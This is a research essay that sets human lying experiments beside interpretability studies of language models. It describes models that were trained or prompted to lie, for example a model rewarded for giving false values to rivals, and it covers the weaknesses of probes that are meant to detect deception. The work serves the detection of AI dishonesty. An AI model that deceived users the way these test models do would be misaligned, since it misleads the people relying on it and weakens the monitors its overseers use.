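# Reading Language Models' Activations During Tests of Lying and Cheating

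## Tests of dishonesty and ways to read a model's activations

Behavioral ethics is the branch of psychology and economics that studies how people behave when they can gain from dishonesty. Its studies usually use a small controlled task in which a participant reports something to the experimenter or another player and earns more money for a false report than for a true one. Researchers now give similar tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can also inspect every number a model computes on the way to an answer. Researchers record these numbers, called activations, and search them for signs that the model separates the true answer from the false one it gives, or alter them to see whether the answer changes. They want to learn whether a model's dishonesty comes about the way a person's does or whether only the behavior is similar.

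*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a very simple test of dishonesty. The model reads that an access flag has the value 1 or 0. A user then introduces himself as an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google, with rewards that penalized honesty to rivals. A true answer to an ally earned +1 and a false one −1, while a false answer to a rival earned +1.5 and a true one −2. After training, the model gave allies the true value in at least 99.8% of test trials and gave rivals the false value in every trial.

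Jayabahu also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to the model's activations just before the answer. On the rival trials, where every answer was false, the probe still sorted the trials perfectly by the flag's true value. Jayabahu does not conclude from this that the model knew the truth and lied. The prompt had stated the flag's value, so the probe may have picked up a leftover copy of the prompt, and a model does not necessarily believe or use a value that a probe can recover.

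### What a false answer leaves open

Without the probe, the only evidence of lying is the false answer, and that evidence is weak. The model may lack the fact or have guessed. It may also be playing a persona, a character whose beliefs differ from what the model otherwise treats as true, as when a user asks how a flat-earther would describe the horizon.

A lie is a statement that the speaker makes while representing it as false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use roughly this definition in *Did you lie?* and note that everyday usage tends to require an intent to deceive as well. Deception is broader and includes any attempt, successful or not, to cause a false belief in someone, whether by a lie, an omission or a misleading truth. An error is a false statement that the speaker does not represent as false, because the speaker either believes it or is guessing. So a model that has learned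 in training to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other color. Cooney and colleagues point out that it might instead have come to accept the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a conditioned reflex.

The standard precaution against mistaking ignorance for lying is to ask each question twice. Cooney and colleagues ask a model trivia questions under a neutral prompt, keep only those it answers correctly, and then ask them again under a prompt that induces lying. This excludes most false answers that come from ignorance, but not those that come from role-play. Cooney and colleagues concede that some of their prompts may lead the model to adopt the false belief along with the role, in which case its answer is not a lie by their definition.

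Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, express the same comparison in probabilities. They define the rate of hallucination, meaning unintended falsehood, as 1 − P(truth) when the model answers normally, and the rate of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where the prompt either orders a lie or makes one useful. If a model gets 5% of a set of questions wrong normally and 95% wrong when it plays a salesman with something to hide, ignorance explains little of the second figure, though any particular false answer could still be an ordinary mistake.

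The answer key can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model to recheck a benchmark in which models answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the official answer in 13% of the cases labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. Some of the answers labeled lies may therefore have been correct.

Evidence that a model represents its statement as false therefore has to come from somewhere other than the statement. Cooney and colleagues divide this evidence into behavior in other contexts, readings of the model's internals, and facts about how the model acquired the belief, such as a prompt that supplied it. One of their models had learned to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, but when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine verb form. They acknowledge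 that testing a lie detector this way is circular. Proving that a model holds the contrary belief already requires detecting the lie by some means, so detectors can be tested only on lies that somebody could catch.

### Four tasks from research on people

Experimenters who study people cannot see what a participant believes either, so they control what is true and which statements are rewarded.

The private die roll comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). At the end of unrelated laboratory sessions in Zurich, students learned that a die roll would set a small extra payment for filling in a questionnaire. Each student rolled in private and was asked to remember the first roll and type it into a computer. Reporting a 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited everyone to roll again to check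 that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not reveal whether a student had lied.

If everyone reported honestly, about 16.7% of people, or one in six, would report each payoff. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0% claimed five francs, 27.2% claimed four, and 6.4% reported a 6, which pays nothing. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi convert these differences from 16.7% into shares of people as follows.

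- *Honest participants.* Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so they take everyone who reported one to be honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the honest share is about 6 × 6.4% = 39%.
- *Participants who lie to the maximum.* Let m be the share of people who would claim five francs whatever they rolled. One person in six really rolls a 5 and reports it. Of the other five-sixths, a share m claims it falsely. Then 35% = 16.7% + (5/6)m, which gives m = (35% − 16.7%) × 6/5 = 22%.

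Both figures are upper limits. Someone might falsely report a 6 to look honest, and someone who only sometimes lies by reporting a 5 still adds to the excess of 5s. At least one participant in ten must have falsely reported a 4, since 27.2% reported a 4 and only about 16.7% can have rolled one. A person willing to lie for money has no financial reason to stop at four francs. Reluctance to take the full amount seems to explain little of this restraint. When 34 other participants chose a payment between zero and five francs with no die, and so no lie involved, 85% took all five.

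None of this shows which individuals lied, since slightly under half of the people who claimed five francs (16.7 out of 35.0) had presumably rolled a 5.

Greene and Paxton (2009) scanned participants' brains during the task in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, so they needed many decisions from each person. They presented the study as research on paranormal ability to predict the future. In each trial, the participant saw a stake of $3 to $7 and silently predicted a computerized coin flip. In 70 control trials, the participant recorded the prediction with a button before the flip, which ruled out cheating. In 70 other trials, the participant pressed a button at random, watched the flip, and then reported whether the prediction had been right. The participant won the stake after reporting a correct prediction and lost it after reporting a wrong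 one.

Participants would guess about 50% of the coin flips correctly by chance. Greene and Paxton classed 14 of their 35 participants as dishonest because they claimed at least 69% wins, a score that luck alone would produce less than once in a thousand times. On average, these 14 claimed 84%. With enough coin flips, an experimenter can therefore identify dishonest people, which a single die roll doesn't allow, but still can't tell which of their claims are lies. Someone who claims 84% probably won about 50% of the flips honestly and lied about another 34%, so about 40% of their claimed wins are false.

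In the sender–receiver game, a lie can leave a second person with less money. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) describes the rules and results of the version that the economist Uri Gneezy published in 2005. There are two options, A and B, and only the sender knows how much each pays the two players. The sender tells the receiver either "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the reverse. The receiver, who knows nothing else, then picks an option for both. In all three of Gneezy's treatments, A pays the receiver more and B pays the sender more, so the message recommending B is false.

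| Treatment | A pays sender / receiver | B pays sender / receiver | Senders who sent the false message | Players who chose B when no message was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% | 91% |

The last column is a control in which the first player simply chose an option. The choice took effect with 80% probability, to match the roughly 80% of receivers who followed the message they got. If people didn't mind lying, the last two columns would be the same. They differ by 25 to 39 percentage points, so Gneezy concluded that people dislike lying itself as well as harming others. People also lied less when the lie did more harm. Between treatments 1 and 2, the sender's gain stays at one dollar, the receiver's loss grows from one dollar to ten, and lying falls by half.

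The experimenter knows the payoffs and sees the message, so they can identify every false message. Intent is harder to identify, because a sender who expects disbelief can deceive by sending the true message, and a count of false messages misses this. The game needs little change to work with language models. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, six such scenarios, in which it saw the payoffs and chose between two messages to a trusting receiver. They also swapped the order of the messages to make sure that the model was not just picking whichever came first.

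The spot-the-difference task lets researchers detect repeated cheating trial by trial. In the version used by Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023) in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, participants look at two cartoon images for six seconds and then answer yes or no to whether they found all three differences. The instructions promise three differences in every pair, but a quarter of the pairs have two and another quarter have one. A yes earns 5, 20 or 40 cents depending on the stated difficulty. Participants have to point out the differences in only about a tenth of trials, which the experimenters announce beforehand. They would earn about 4 euros if they never cheated and about 25 euros if they always did.

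A yes to a pair with fewer than three differences is false, so the experimenter can identify it immediately. On average, participants gave that answer in 43% of the trials that counted, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 100%. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) explains why identifying individual lies matters for brain imaging. In a coin-flip study, the trials that look like cheating include both lies and honest wins, so a researcher cannot match brain activity to the lies. In the spot-the-difference task, however, an honest miscount can also lead to a false yes, which is scored as cheating.

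Research on models needs a label for each response, because nobody can train a classifier to recognize lies knowing only that about 22% of an unlabeled set are lies. The experimenter usually knows the true answer on each trial given to a model, so these studies are more like spot-the-difference than the die roll. As in spot-the-difference, though, a wrong answer may be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

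### From text to a probe's score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers; the models in Jayabahu's experiments have between 28 and 64. For one token, Huan and colleagues write the work of layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

Here h(l) is the token's vector after the layer. The term a(l) comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream. Later layers take this total as input. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible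 next token.

Activations can be read well before that point. Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the final conversion to the vectors at intermediate layers. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared there before the model had produced any of its answer.

A linear probe reads the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds the products, and adds a constant:

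s = w·h + b.

The logistic function then converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, say lie = 1 and honest = 0, and adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to the labels.

If a model's activation had only two numbers, a fitted probe might have w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. For a statement with activation h = (2.0, 0.6), the score is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.7 and p is about 0.85, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe classifies the statement as a lie. For another with h = (0.4, 1.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 1 = −1 and p is about 0.27, so the probe classifies it as honest. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers. The 0.85 means that the activation is well toward the side where the examples labeled "lie" fell. If all those examples were also rude,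 for instance, the probe may be measuring rudeness.

Researchers judge probes mostly by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1.0, and a value near zero means the probe sorts almost perfectly in reverse. Jayabahu found this with a probe trained to read the flag from conversations with allies alone, which scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true value and the value the model ought to report are always the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so the allies-only probe could have learned to read either one.

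AUROC also does not account for the choice of alarm threshold, which matters for a monitor that checks many honest exchanges and so must keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, using the activations of one model as it processed records of another model's work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

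Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. It is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. If a tenth of the answers are lies, a detector that calls everything honest is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

### Reading, changing and varying

An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract some property of the situation, such as the true value of the flag, but the model may not use that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this problem in a setting where researchers instruct a model to answer truthfully, instruct it to answer deceptively, or give it a neutral instruction. Earlier work had found that a probe could predict the model's answer under all three instructions, and the paper tries to separate what such a probe reads from what drives the model's behavior.

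Changing a model's internal state tests more directly whether the model uses it. In steering, a researcher picks a direction v in activation space and adds a multiple of it while the model runs, h ← h + λv. Huan and colleagues derived their direction from the differences between a model's activations on the two prompts in each of 200 matched pairs, one calling for an untruth and the other for the truth. A positive λ should then produce more lying and a negative λ less. In ablation, the researcher sets the output of one component to zero on prompts that normally produce a lie and measures how much more likely a true answer becomes. If the model still lies, either that component was not necessary for the lie or other components compensated for its loss.

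Researchers can use sparse autoencoders both to read a model's activations and to change them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express an activation vector as a weighted sum of many fixed directions, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero for any given text. Each direction is called a feature and is labeled according to the texts on which it is active. A researcher can check whether a feature labeled "deception" is active, or turn it up. Berg and Lulla note that language models write these labels from activation patterns, which risks circularity, and their own results also give reason to doubt the labels. Three features that they found by searching the labels for words like "narcissistic" changed the model's answers on a personality questionnaire but not its choices in concrete scenarios. Three others, chosen because their activations differed most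 between manipulative and prosocial answers, changed both.

An intervention can also alter a model's behavior by damaging its ability to answer coherently. If the model stops lying for that reason, we learn little about lying. When Berg and Lulla turned up five features at once instead of three, the model failed to give usable answers to 75% of the items on one of their tests.

Researchers can also keep the probe fixed, change one thing about the task at a time, and see which changes affect its reading. Gneezy made this kind of change in a behavioral experiment when he raised the receiver's loss and left the sender's gain alone. With a model, researchers can change the stakes, the listener or a single word and record the activations each time. Another of Jayabahu's experiments, which tried 14 wordings of the instructions on one unchanged model, shows why the probe has to stay the same. A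 single probe, fitted once on a separate wording, recovered the true value with an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000. When a new probe was fitted for each wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Most of that spread came from the refitting and would have looked like a change in the model.

The human results give these methods something definite to look for. People lie more when lying pays more, less when it hurts someone more, and often by less than they could get away with. A language model trained on human writing, much of it about people in such positions, could reproduce this pattern in two ways. It might share a mechanism with people, meaning that the same causal steps lead to the false statement, whatever the physical parts. It would represent the truth, weigh the gain from lying against the harm, and lie or tell the truth depending on the result. Or it might have learned what a tempted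 person tends to say next, without any of those steps. Either model could send Gneezy's false message half the time in his third treatment and a sixth of the time in his second. What would differ inside the two models, and could a probe or an intervention find it?

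## What experiments on people show about how dishonesty works

To tell whether a model lies the way people do, we need to know how people lie. Researchers agree fairly well on how much people lie for money, but much less on what happens in someone's mind just before a lie, which matters most for the comparison with models.

### How much people lie when nobody can catch them

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which people privately rolled a die, flipped a coin or made a similar draw and then reported the result for money. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. To compare experiments with different payoffs, Abeler and colleagues put every report on a scale from −1 to +1:

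r = (π − E) / (E − π_min) if π is below E, and r = (π − E) / (π_max − E) otherwise.

π is the payoff someone claims, π_min and π_max are the lowest and highest possible payoffs, and E is what an honest person would earn on average. In the Zurich die roll, which paid zero to five francs, E is 2.5, so a claim of four francs scores (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. The average score would be about 0 if everyone were honest and 1 if everyone claimed the maximum. The actual average was 0.234, equivalent to an average claim of about 3.1 francs in Zurich, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

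Higher stakes barely changed this. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar was associated with a change of at most 0.005 in the average report. Averages can still hide differences between people. In *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance to trading off honesty* (Dogan, Morishima and colleagues, 2016), 32 volunteers played a chief executive who could report a company's true earnings or inflate them. Honesty cost them between zero and four francs per decision. People who valued honesty highly and people who didn't made similar choices when it cost little, but their choices diverged as the cost rose.

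*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered 565 experiments and more kinds of task, including the matrix task, in which people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10 and then report how many grids they solved. Similar shares of participants lied in die-roll tasks (52%, an upper limit) and matrix tasks (48%), but the liars in matrix tasks exaggerated much less. One likely reason is that a perfect score would have looked suspicious. Anyone can roll the best number, but in 91% of the matrix experiments no participant solved every grid.

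The methods blog Data Colada objects that even experiments as simple as private coin flips differ too much for their average to be meaningful. The objection seems fair for a figure like 52%, which depends on which experiments people happened to run. It is weaker against the finding that most people stop short of the maximum, because that pattern appears in nearly every individual experiment.

The best-known explanation for this restraint is the self-image account, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008. They argued that people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. This would explain the students in Zurich who claimed four francs instead of five.

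Abeler and colleagues tested competing explanations for why people lie or tell the truth in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the better-paying outcome. When the experimenters raised the true chance of that outcome from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie was the same in both cases, but a claim of good luck is easier to believe when good luck is common. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could look up the result. Participants knew the truth either way, so concern for their self-image can't explain the difference. Of the explanations tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest fitted the results.

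### Findings that did not hold up

Some of the most famous evidence for the self-image account has failed to replicate. In Mazar, Amir and Ariely's original experiment, people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer matrices than people who had recalled ten books from high school, apparently because the reminder made cheating harder to reconcile with a good self-image. Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment in 2018. In the main analysis, people who had recalled the commandments reported 0.11 *more* matrices, a difference that could easily be chance.

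A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The same team could not reproduce the effect in 2020, and a year later other researchers showed that the paper's field data, supposedly from a car insurer, were fabricated. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* then retracted the paper. In 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers over problems with their data, one claiming that cheating makes people more creative and the other that acting inauthentically makes people feel morally impure.

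Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty, so journals had probably favored striking results over dull ones. Still, estimates of how much people lie overall rest on far more data than any of the retracted findings, and dozens of laboratories have reproduced the die-roll result. Researchers who want to check whether a model cheats like a person should compare it with well-supported results like these. As far as anyone can tell, reciting the Ten Commandments does not make people cheat less, so a model that cheated less after reciting them would match a famous paper but not human behavior.

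### Will and grace

People who stay honest when they could profit from lying might be resisting temptation, which Greene and Paxton called the "will" hypothesis, or they might feel little temptation, the "grace" hypothesis. Honesty requires cognitive control, the mental effort of holding back one response to give another, only if the will hypothesis is right. Later writers have usually added to the grace hypothesis the claim that dishonesty requires this control, because a liar has to suppress the truth.

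The coin-flip experiment lets researchers test whether honesty takes effort. They compare losses people had to accept, because they had recorded their predictions beforehand, with losses they could have lied about. If honesty takes effort, honest people should be slower and show more activity in control areas at the front of the brain when they could have lied.

Greene and Paxton found no sign that the 14 people they classed as honest were resisting a temptation to lie. These people took an average of 556 milliseconds to report a loss they could have lied about and 580 to report one they couldn't, a difference well within chance. Their brain scans showed no difference either, even with a much more lenient statistical threshold in the areas where one was most likely. The 14 people classed as dishonest took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have lied about and 611 to report one they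 couldn't, and brain areas involved in control were more active when they admitted the loss. These areas were also more active, though less widely, when they reported wins they could have made up. Greene and Paxton concluded that, at least for consistently honest people, honesty comes from not being tempted, which they called "grace", rather than from resisting temptation. They noted that these people might have felt a temptation early in the session and put it aside for good.

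Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, gave 40 people the spot-the-difference task. Participants cheated on 26% of their chances on average, but half cheated on 14% or less. They cheated more when the lie was smaller, on 36% of pairs with two differences and 16% of pairs with one. The size of the reward had no detectable effect on how much they cheated.

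The main result concerned two control areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the left inferior frontal gyrus. Both were more active in frequent cheaters when they answered honestly than when they cheated. To predict individual answers, Speer and colleagues fitted a model of roughly this form:

log-odds of cheating = −1.58 + 0.13A + 0.42F + 1.60C − 0.38(F × C).

A and F are activity in the cingulate and frontal areas on that trial, and C is how much the person cheats overall, in standard deviations from the average. The effect of frontal activity is therefore 0.42 − 0.38C. For an average participant (C = 0), more activity goes with more cheating. For someone two standard deviations above average, the effect is 0.42 − 0.76 = −0.34, so more activity goes with more honesty. Speer and colleagues concluded that people use cognitive control to override their moral default, the honest or dishonest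 response they tend to give without effort. On this view, honesty takes effort for people who usually cheat, as the "will" hypothesis holds, and comes without effort to people who are usually honest, as the "grace" hypothesis holds.

The "will" half depends on few people. The effect changes sign at C = 0.42/0.38, or about 1.1 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to cheating on about 55% of chances. Most of the 40 participants cheated far less often than that.

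### What a brain scan can establish

These studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. In Greene and Paxton's scans, each measurement covered a block of tissue 3 by 3 by 5 millimeters, which contains an enormous number of nerve cells. In a language model, researchers can measure individual activations directly and without this delay.

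A more basic difficulty is inferring a mental process from an active brain area. Suppose an area is active in 80% of tasks that require self-control and 40% of tasks that don't, and that before the scan we thought there was a 50% chance that the task required self-control. Seeing activity there raises that probability only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Psychologists call this the problem of reverse inference, and it is serious because most areas are active in many different tasks.

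Speer and colleagues tried to reduce it by comparing their results with Neurosynth, a database that pools activity maps from many published studies. The control areas overlapped with its map for cognitive control. A second set of areas, more active in honest people when they had a chance to cheat, overlapped with its map for thinking about oneself. Speer and colleagues took this second overlap as support for the self-image account. The same areas are active when people consider what others are thinking or imagine the past and future. Speer and colleagues think these activities are unlikely explanations here, partly because the task has no identifiable victim to think about. But a participant could well have been thinking about the experimenter, and Abeler and colleagues' results suggest that people care what the experimenter would conclude.

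Greene and Paxton's results also have more than one possible explanation. Control activity in dishonest people might come from suppressing the truth, from trying and failing to resist temptation, or from deciding whether to lie. Greene and Paxton lean toward the last, since the activity appeared whether these people lied or not. Their statistical model of activity in five brain areas accounted for 79% of the variation in how often people claimed to win. But they had chosen the model's variables from a larger set using the same 35 people, and had not tested it on anyone else. Stanford Law School's *fMRI and Lying* (2009) noted that at least two American companies were already selling lie detection by brain scan.

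In the commentary, Abe asked whether overriding an honest default is the same process as overriding a dishonest one. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) went back to their 40 scans to find out, in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*. Average activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus was the same in both cases, but the pattern of activity within it differed. A classifier much like the linear probes used on models could tell cheaters being honest from honest people cheating with 78% accuracy. The area may register whether an action is right or wrong, or the two groups may be suppressing different things, with cheaters suppressing a desire for money and honest people a concern for self-image. The classifier can't settle this because it shows only that the patterns differ, and nobody in these experiments altered the activity to see whether behavior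 would change.

### Time pressure, stress and missed goals

Experimenters can interfere with deliberation much more easily than with a brain area, for instance by hurrying people or giving them something to memorize. Both should increase lying if honesty takes effort, and reduce it if lying takes effort.

Valerio Capraro found in 2017 that people who had to decide quickly in a sender–receiver game were more honest than people who had to wait. He found the same in a larger experiment with Jonathan Schulz and David Rand in 2019. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), people reported die rolls while remembering a string of letters, and those with longer strings lied less. By contrast, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues found in 2012 that people lied more about die rolls when they had to report quickly, which suggests that honesty takes self-control. Studies in which people cheat more after a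 tiring task also support this view, but they are hard to rely on because 23 laboratories jointly tested such tasks in 2016 and found almost no effect on self-control.

Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that the effect of intuition depends on who the lie harms. When the victim was abstract, such as an experimenter's budget, pushing people toward intuition made more of them lie and increased the size of their lies. When the victim was a particular person, it had no significant effect. This fits the victimless die roll better than Capraro's games, where hurried people were more honest rather than equally honest. The victim also matters when people aren't hurried. In *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016) found that 25 women made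 fewer dishonest choices when they believed they were taking money from a human partner than when they thought the partner was a computer.

Two later experiments suggest that a person's moral default also matters. Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, used a questionnaire and a dice task to select adolescents with high or low honesty. The adolescents then did spot-the-difference trials in which they had to either answer within 1.2 seconds or think for at least three. When dishonesty had no victim, hurrying made the honest group more honest and the dishonest group less honest. When there was a victim, hurrying made both groups more honest.

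In the stress experiment by Speer and colleagues, some participants held a hand in ice water and did mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly experimenter, while others had lukewarm water and easy sums. Afterward the two groups cheated equally often on average, on 43% of their chances, but the effect of stress depended on how much each person had cheated beforehand. Frequent cheaters cheated more under stress, while very honest people became slightly more honest.

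Reaction times are harder to interpret than these experiments. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked people which side of a square held more dots and paid ten times as much for answering "right." In their second study, honest people took 665 milliseconds on ambiguous squares and dishonest people took 551, which Li and colleagues read as evidence that honesty takes an effort of will. But someone who has decided to press "right" regardless doesn't need to look at the dots, and will be fast for that reason alone. Li and colleagues also warn against treating slow responses as proof of deliberation.

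Failure can also lead people to cheat. In a 2004 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people made words from sets of letters and scored their own work. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their score than people who had only been asked to do their best, even when no money depended on the goal. The effect was strongest among people who narrowly missed their goal. A near miss may be especially frustrating, or it may tempt people because a small lie is enough to cover it. Speer and colleagues' participants also preferred small lies. An experiment that varied the number of failures while keeping the size of the necessary lie constant could distinguish between these explanations.

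### What would have to be the same

Two people can work out that 18 × 5 is 90 in different ways, one by taking 10 from 100 and the other by adding 50 and 40. They compute the same function, because they give the same answer to the same question, but they use different steps. A computer program could follow the first person's steps exactly, using transistors instead of nerve cells. Two systems can therefore be alike in function, in steps or in physical parts. The neuroscientist David Marr divided the study of vision into similar levels.

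A *shared mechanism* must mean that each step that leads a person to a lie has a counterpart in the model, and that changing either one has the same consequences. Requiring only the same function would be too weak, because a model that only imitates tempted people could meet that standard. Requiring the same physical parts would be too strict, because no language model has an inferior frontal gyrus.

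Human dishonesty, though, has more than one mechanism. An honest person who cheats once and a habitual cheater may give the same false answer by overriding different impulses or none. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, studied lies that benefit both the liar and the listener, which people can tell for selfish or generous reasons. They estimated each person's motive by comparing brain activity during these lies with the same person's activity during plainly selfish and plainly altruistic ones. A language model's processing might therefore resemble that of one kind of human liar and not another.

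If a model does share a mechanism with people, five predictions follow from the human evidence.

1. **The model represents its statement as false.** People who cheat seem to keep track of the truth, since they cheat less often the further they would have to depart from it. Even in people this is partly an assumption, and Greene and Paxton could not say how many of their dishonest participants knew what they were doing. In a model, the true answer should be present when it lies and should affect what it says.

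2. **Its dishonesty responds to what it can gain and to whether the listener can be misled.** The human pattern is quite specific. Across 33 studies that varied the reward, Gerlach and colleagues found that larger rewards increased lying in sender–receiver games but not in die-roll, coin-flip or matrix tasks. People also lie more when the lie is plausible and less when someone can check. A model that lied much more about dice as the prize grew, or lied just as often to a listener who could see the die, would differ from people.

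3. **Overriding a default leaves a sign of conflict.** The sign should appear when the model departs from its usual behavior and be weak or absent when it follows it. For a model trained to be honest, that means conflict when it lies. Conflict on every difficult question, whether or not a lie was available, would only show that the question was hard.

4. **Deliberation and failure shift its behavior as they do in people.** More time to think should move a habitually dishonest model toward honesty and an honest one the other way, at least when nobody in particular gets hurt. Missing a target should increase cheating, most of all just short of it. Since the human results on deliberation conflict, a mismatch here counts for less than a mismatch on gain or plausibility.

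5. **One process serves several forms of dishonesty.** If an internal state causes a model to lie about a die roll, altering that state should also change how it behaves in a sender–receiver game or when it overstates its own work. The human evidence for this is the thinnest of the five. Control areas are active in several kinds of task, and people who lie about dice also tend to cheat outside the laboratory, but Gerlach and colleagues suspect that the standard tasks measure different things. If a model turned out to have separate processes for separate kinds of lie, people might too.

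## Probing whether a lying model represents its statement as false

If models lie the way people do, a lying model should represent its own statement as false. To test this, researchers pick questions that a model can answer, get it to answer some falsely, and train a probe to tell the false answers from the honest ones. Such probes often succeed, but what they detect is unclear because a lie usually differs from an honest answer in several ways. The statement is false, the prompt called for a falsehood, and the model would normally have said something else.

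### How to build a lie probe

The usual experiment has five steps.

1. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. A single right answer could be a lucky guess, so von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, sample five.
2. Induce false answers to the remaining questions. A prompt can order a lie, give the model a role with something to hide, or offer a misleading hint. Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, so a detector could not do well by recognizing one particular wording.
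3. Record activations as the model processes its answer. Some researchers average over all the tokens of the answer. Cooney and colleagues' own method adds a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?", and records the activations at the model's yes or no.
4. Fit a linear probe to the activations from lies and honest answers.
5. Test the probe on topics and situations that the training examples did not include.

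A probe's score means little unless the probe is tested on a different set of responses from the one it was trained on. Within one set, anything that distinguishes the lies from the honest answers, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, can produce a nearly perfect score. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used ten sets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma-2-9B. When they trained and tested a probe on the same set, its AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. A probe they trained on a generic contrast between honest and deceptive instructions averaged only 0.689 across the ten sets.

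### Truth probes and deception probes

A truth probe learns from statements labeled true or false. A deception probe learns from responses labeled by whether the speaker is being honest. The two agree in ordinary cases, but they should disagree in others:

| What the model does | Truth probe | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| States a fact in order to inform | True | Honest |
| States something it represents as false, to mislead | False | Dishonest |
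| Diverts suspicion with a true but irrelevant remark | True | Dishonest |
| Gives an example of a false sentence because the user asked for one | False | Honest |
| States a falsehood that it represents as true | True | Honest |

The second row is the lie. Researchers can't distinguish it from the fourth row with a truth probe alone, or from the third with a deception probe alone. To show that a model lied, they need evidence both that it represents the statement as false and that it is asserting the statement.

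The early papers looked for truth in a model's activations. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues did this without labels, by finding a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, since only one of the two can be true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues later showed that such searches often find some other prominent feature of the text. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on labeled true and false statements. They mainly tested whether a classifier could recognize false statements, which didn't require any deception, although their title says that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these classifiers misclassified negated versions of the statements used in training.

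Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, also in 2023, used simple statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, both affirmative and negated, and found that a linear probe could separate the true ones from the false. A year later, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why probes had trouble with negation. A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" learns a mixture of two directions, one for truth and one that reverses when the sentence contains a "not". Adding negated sentences to the training data separates the two.

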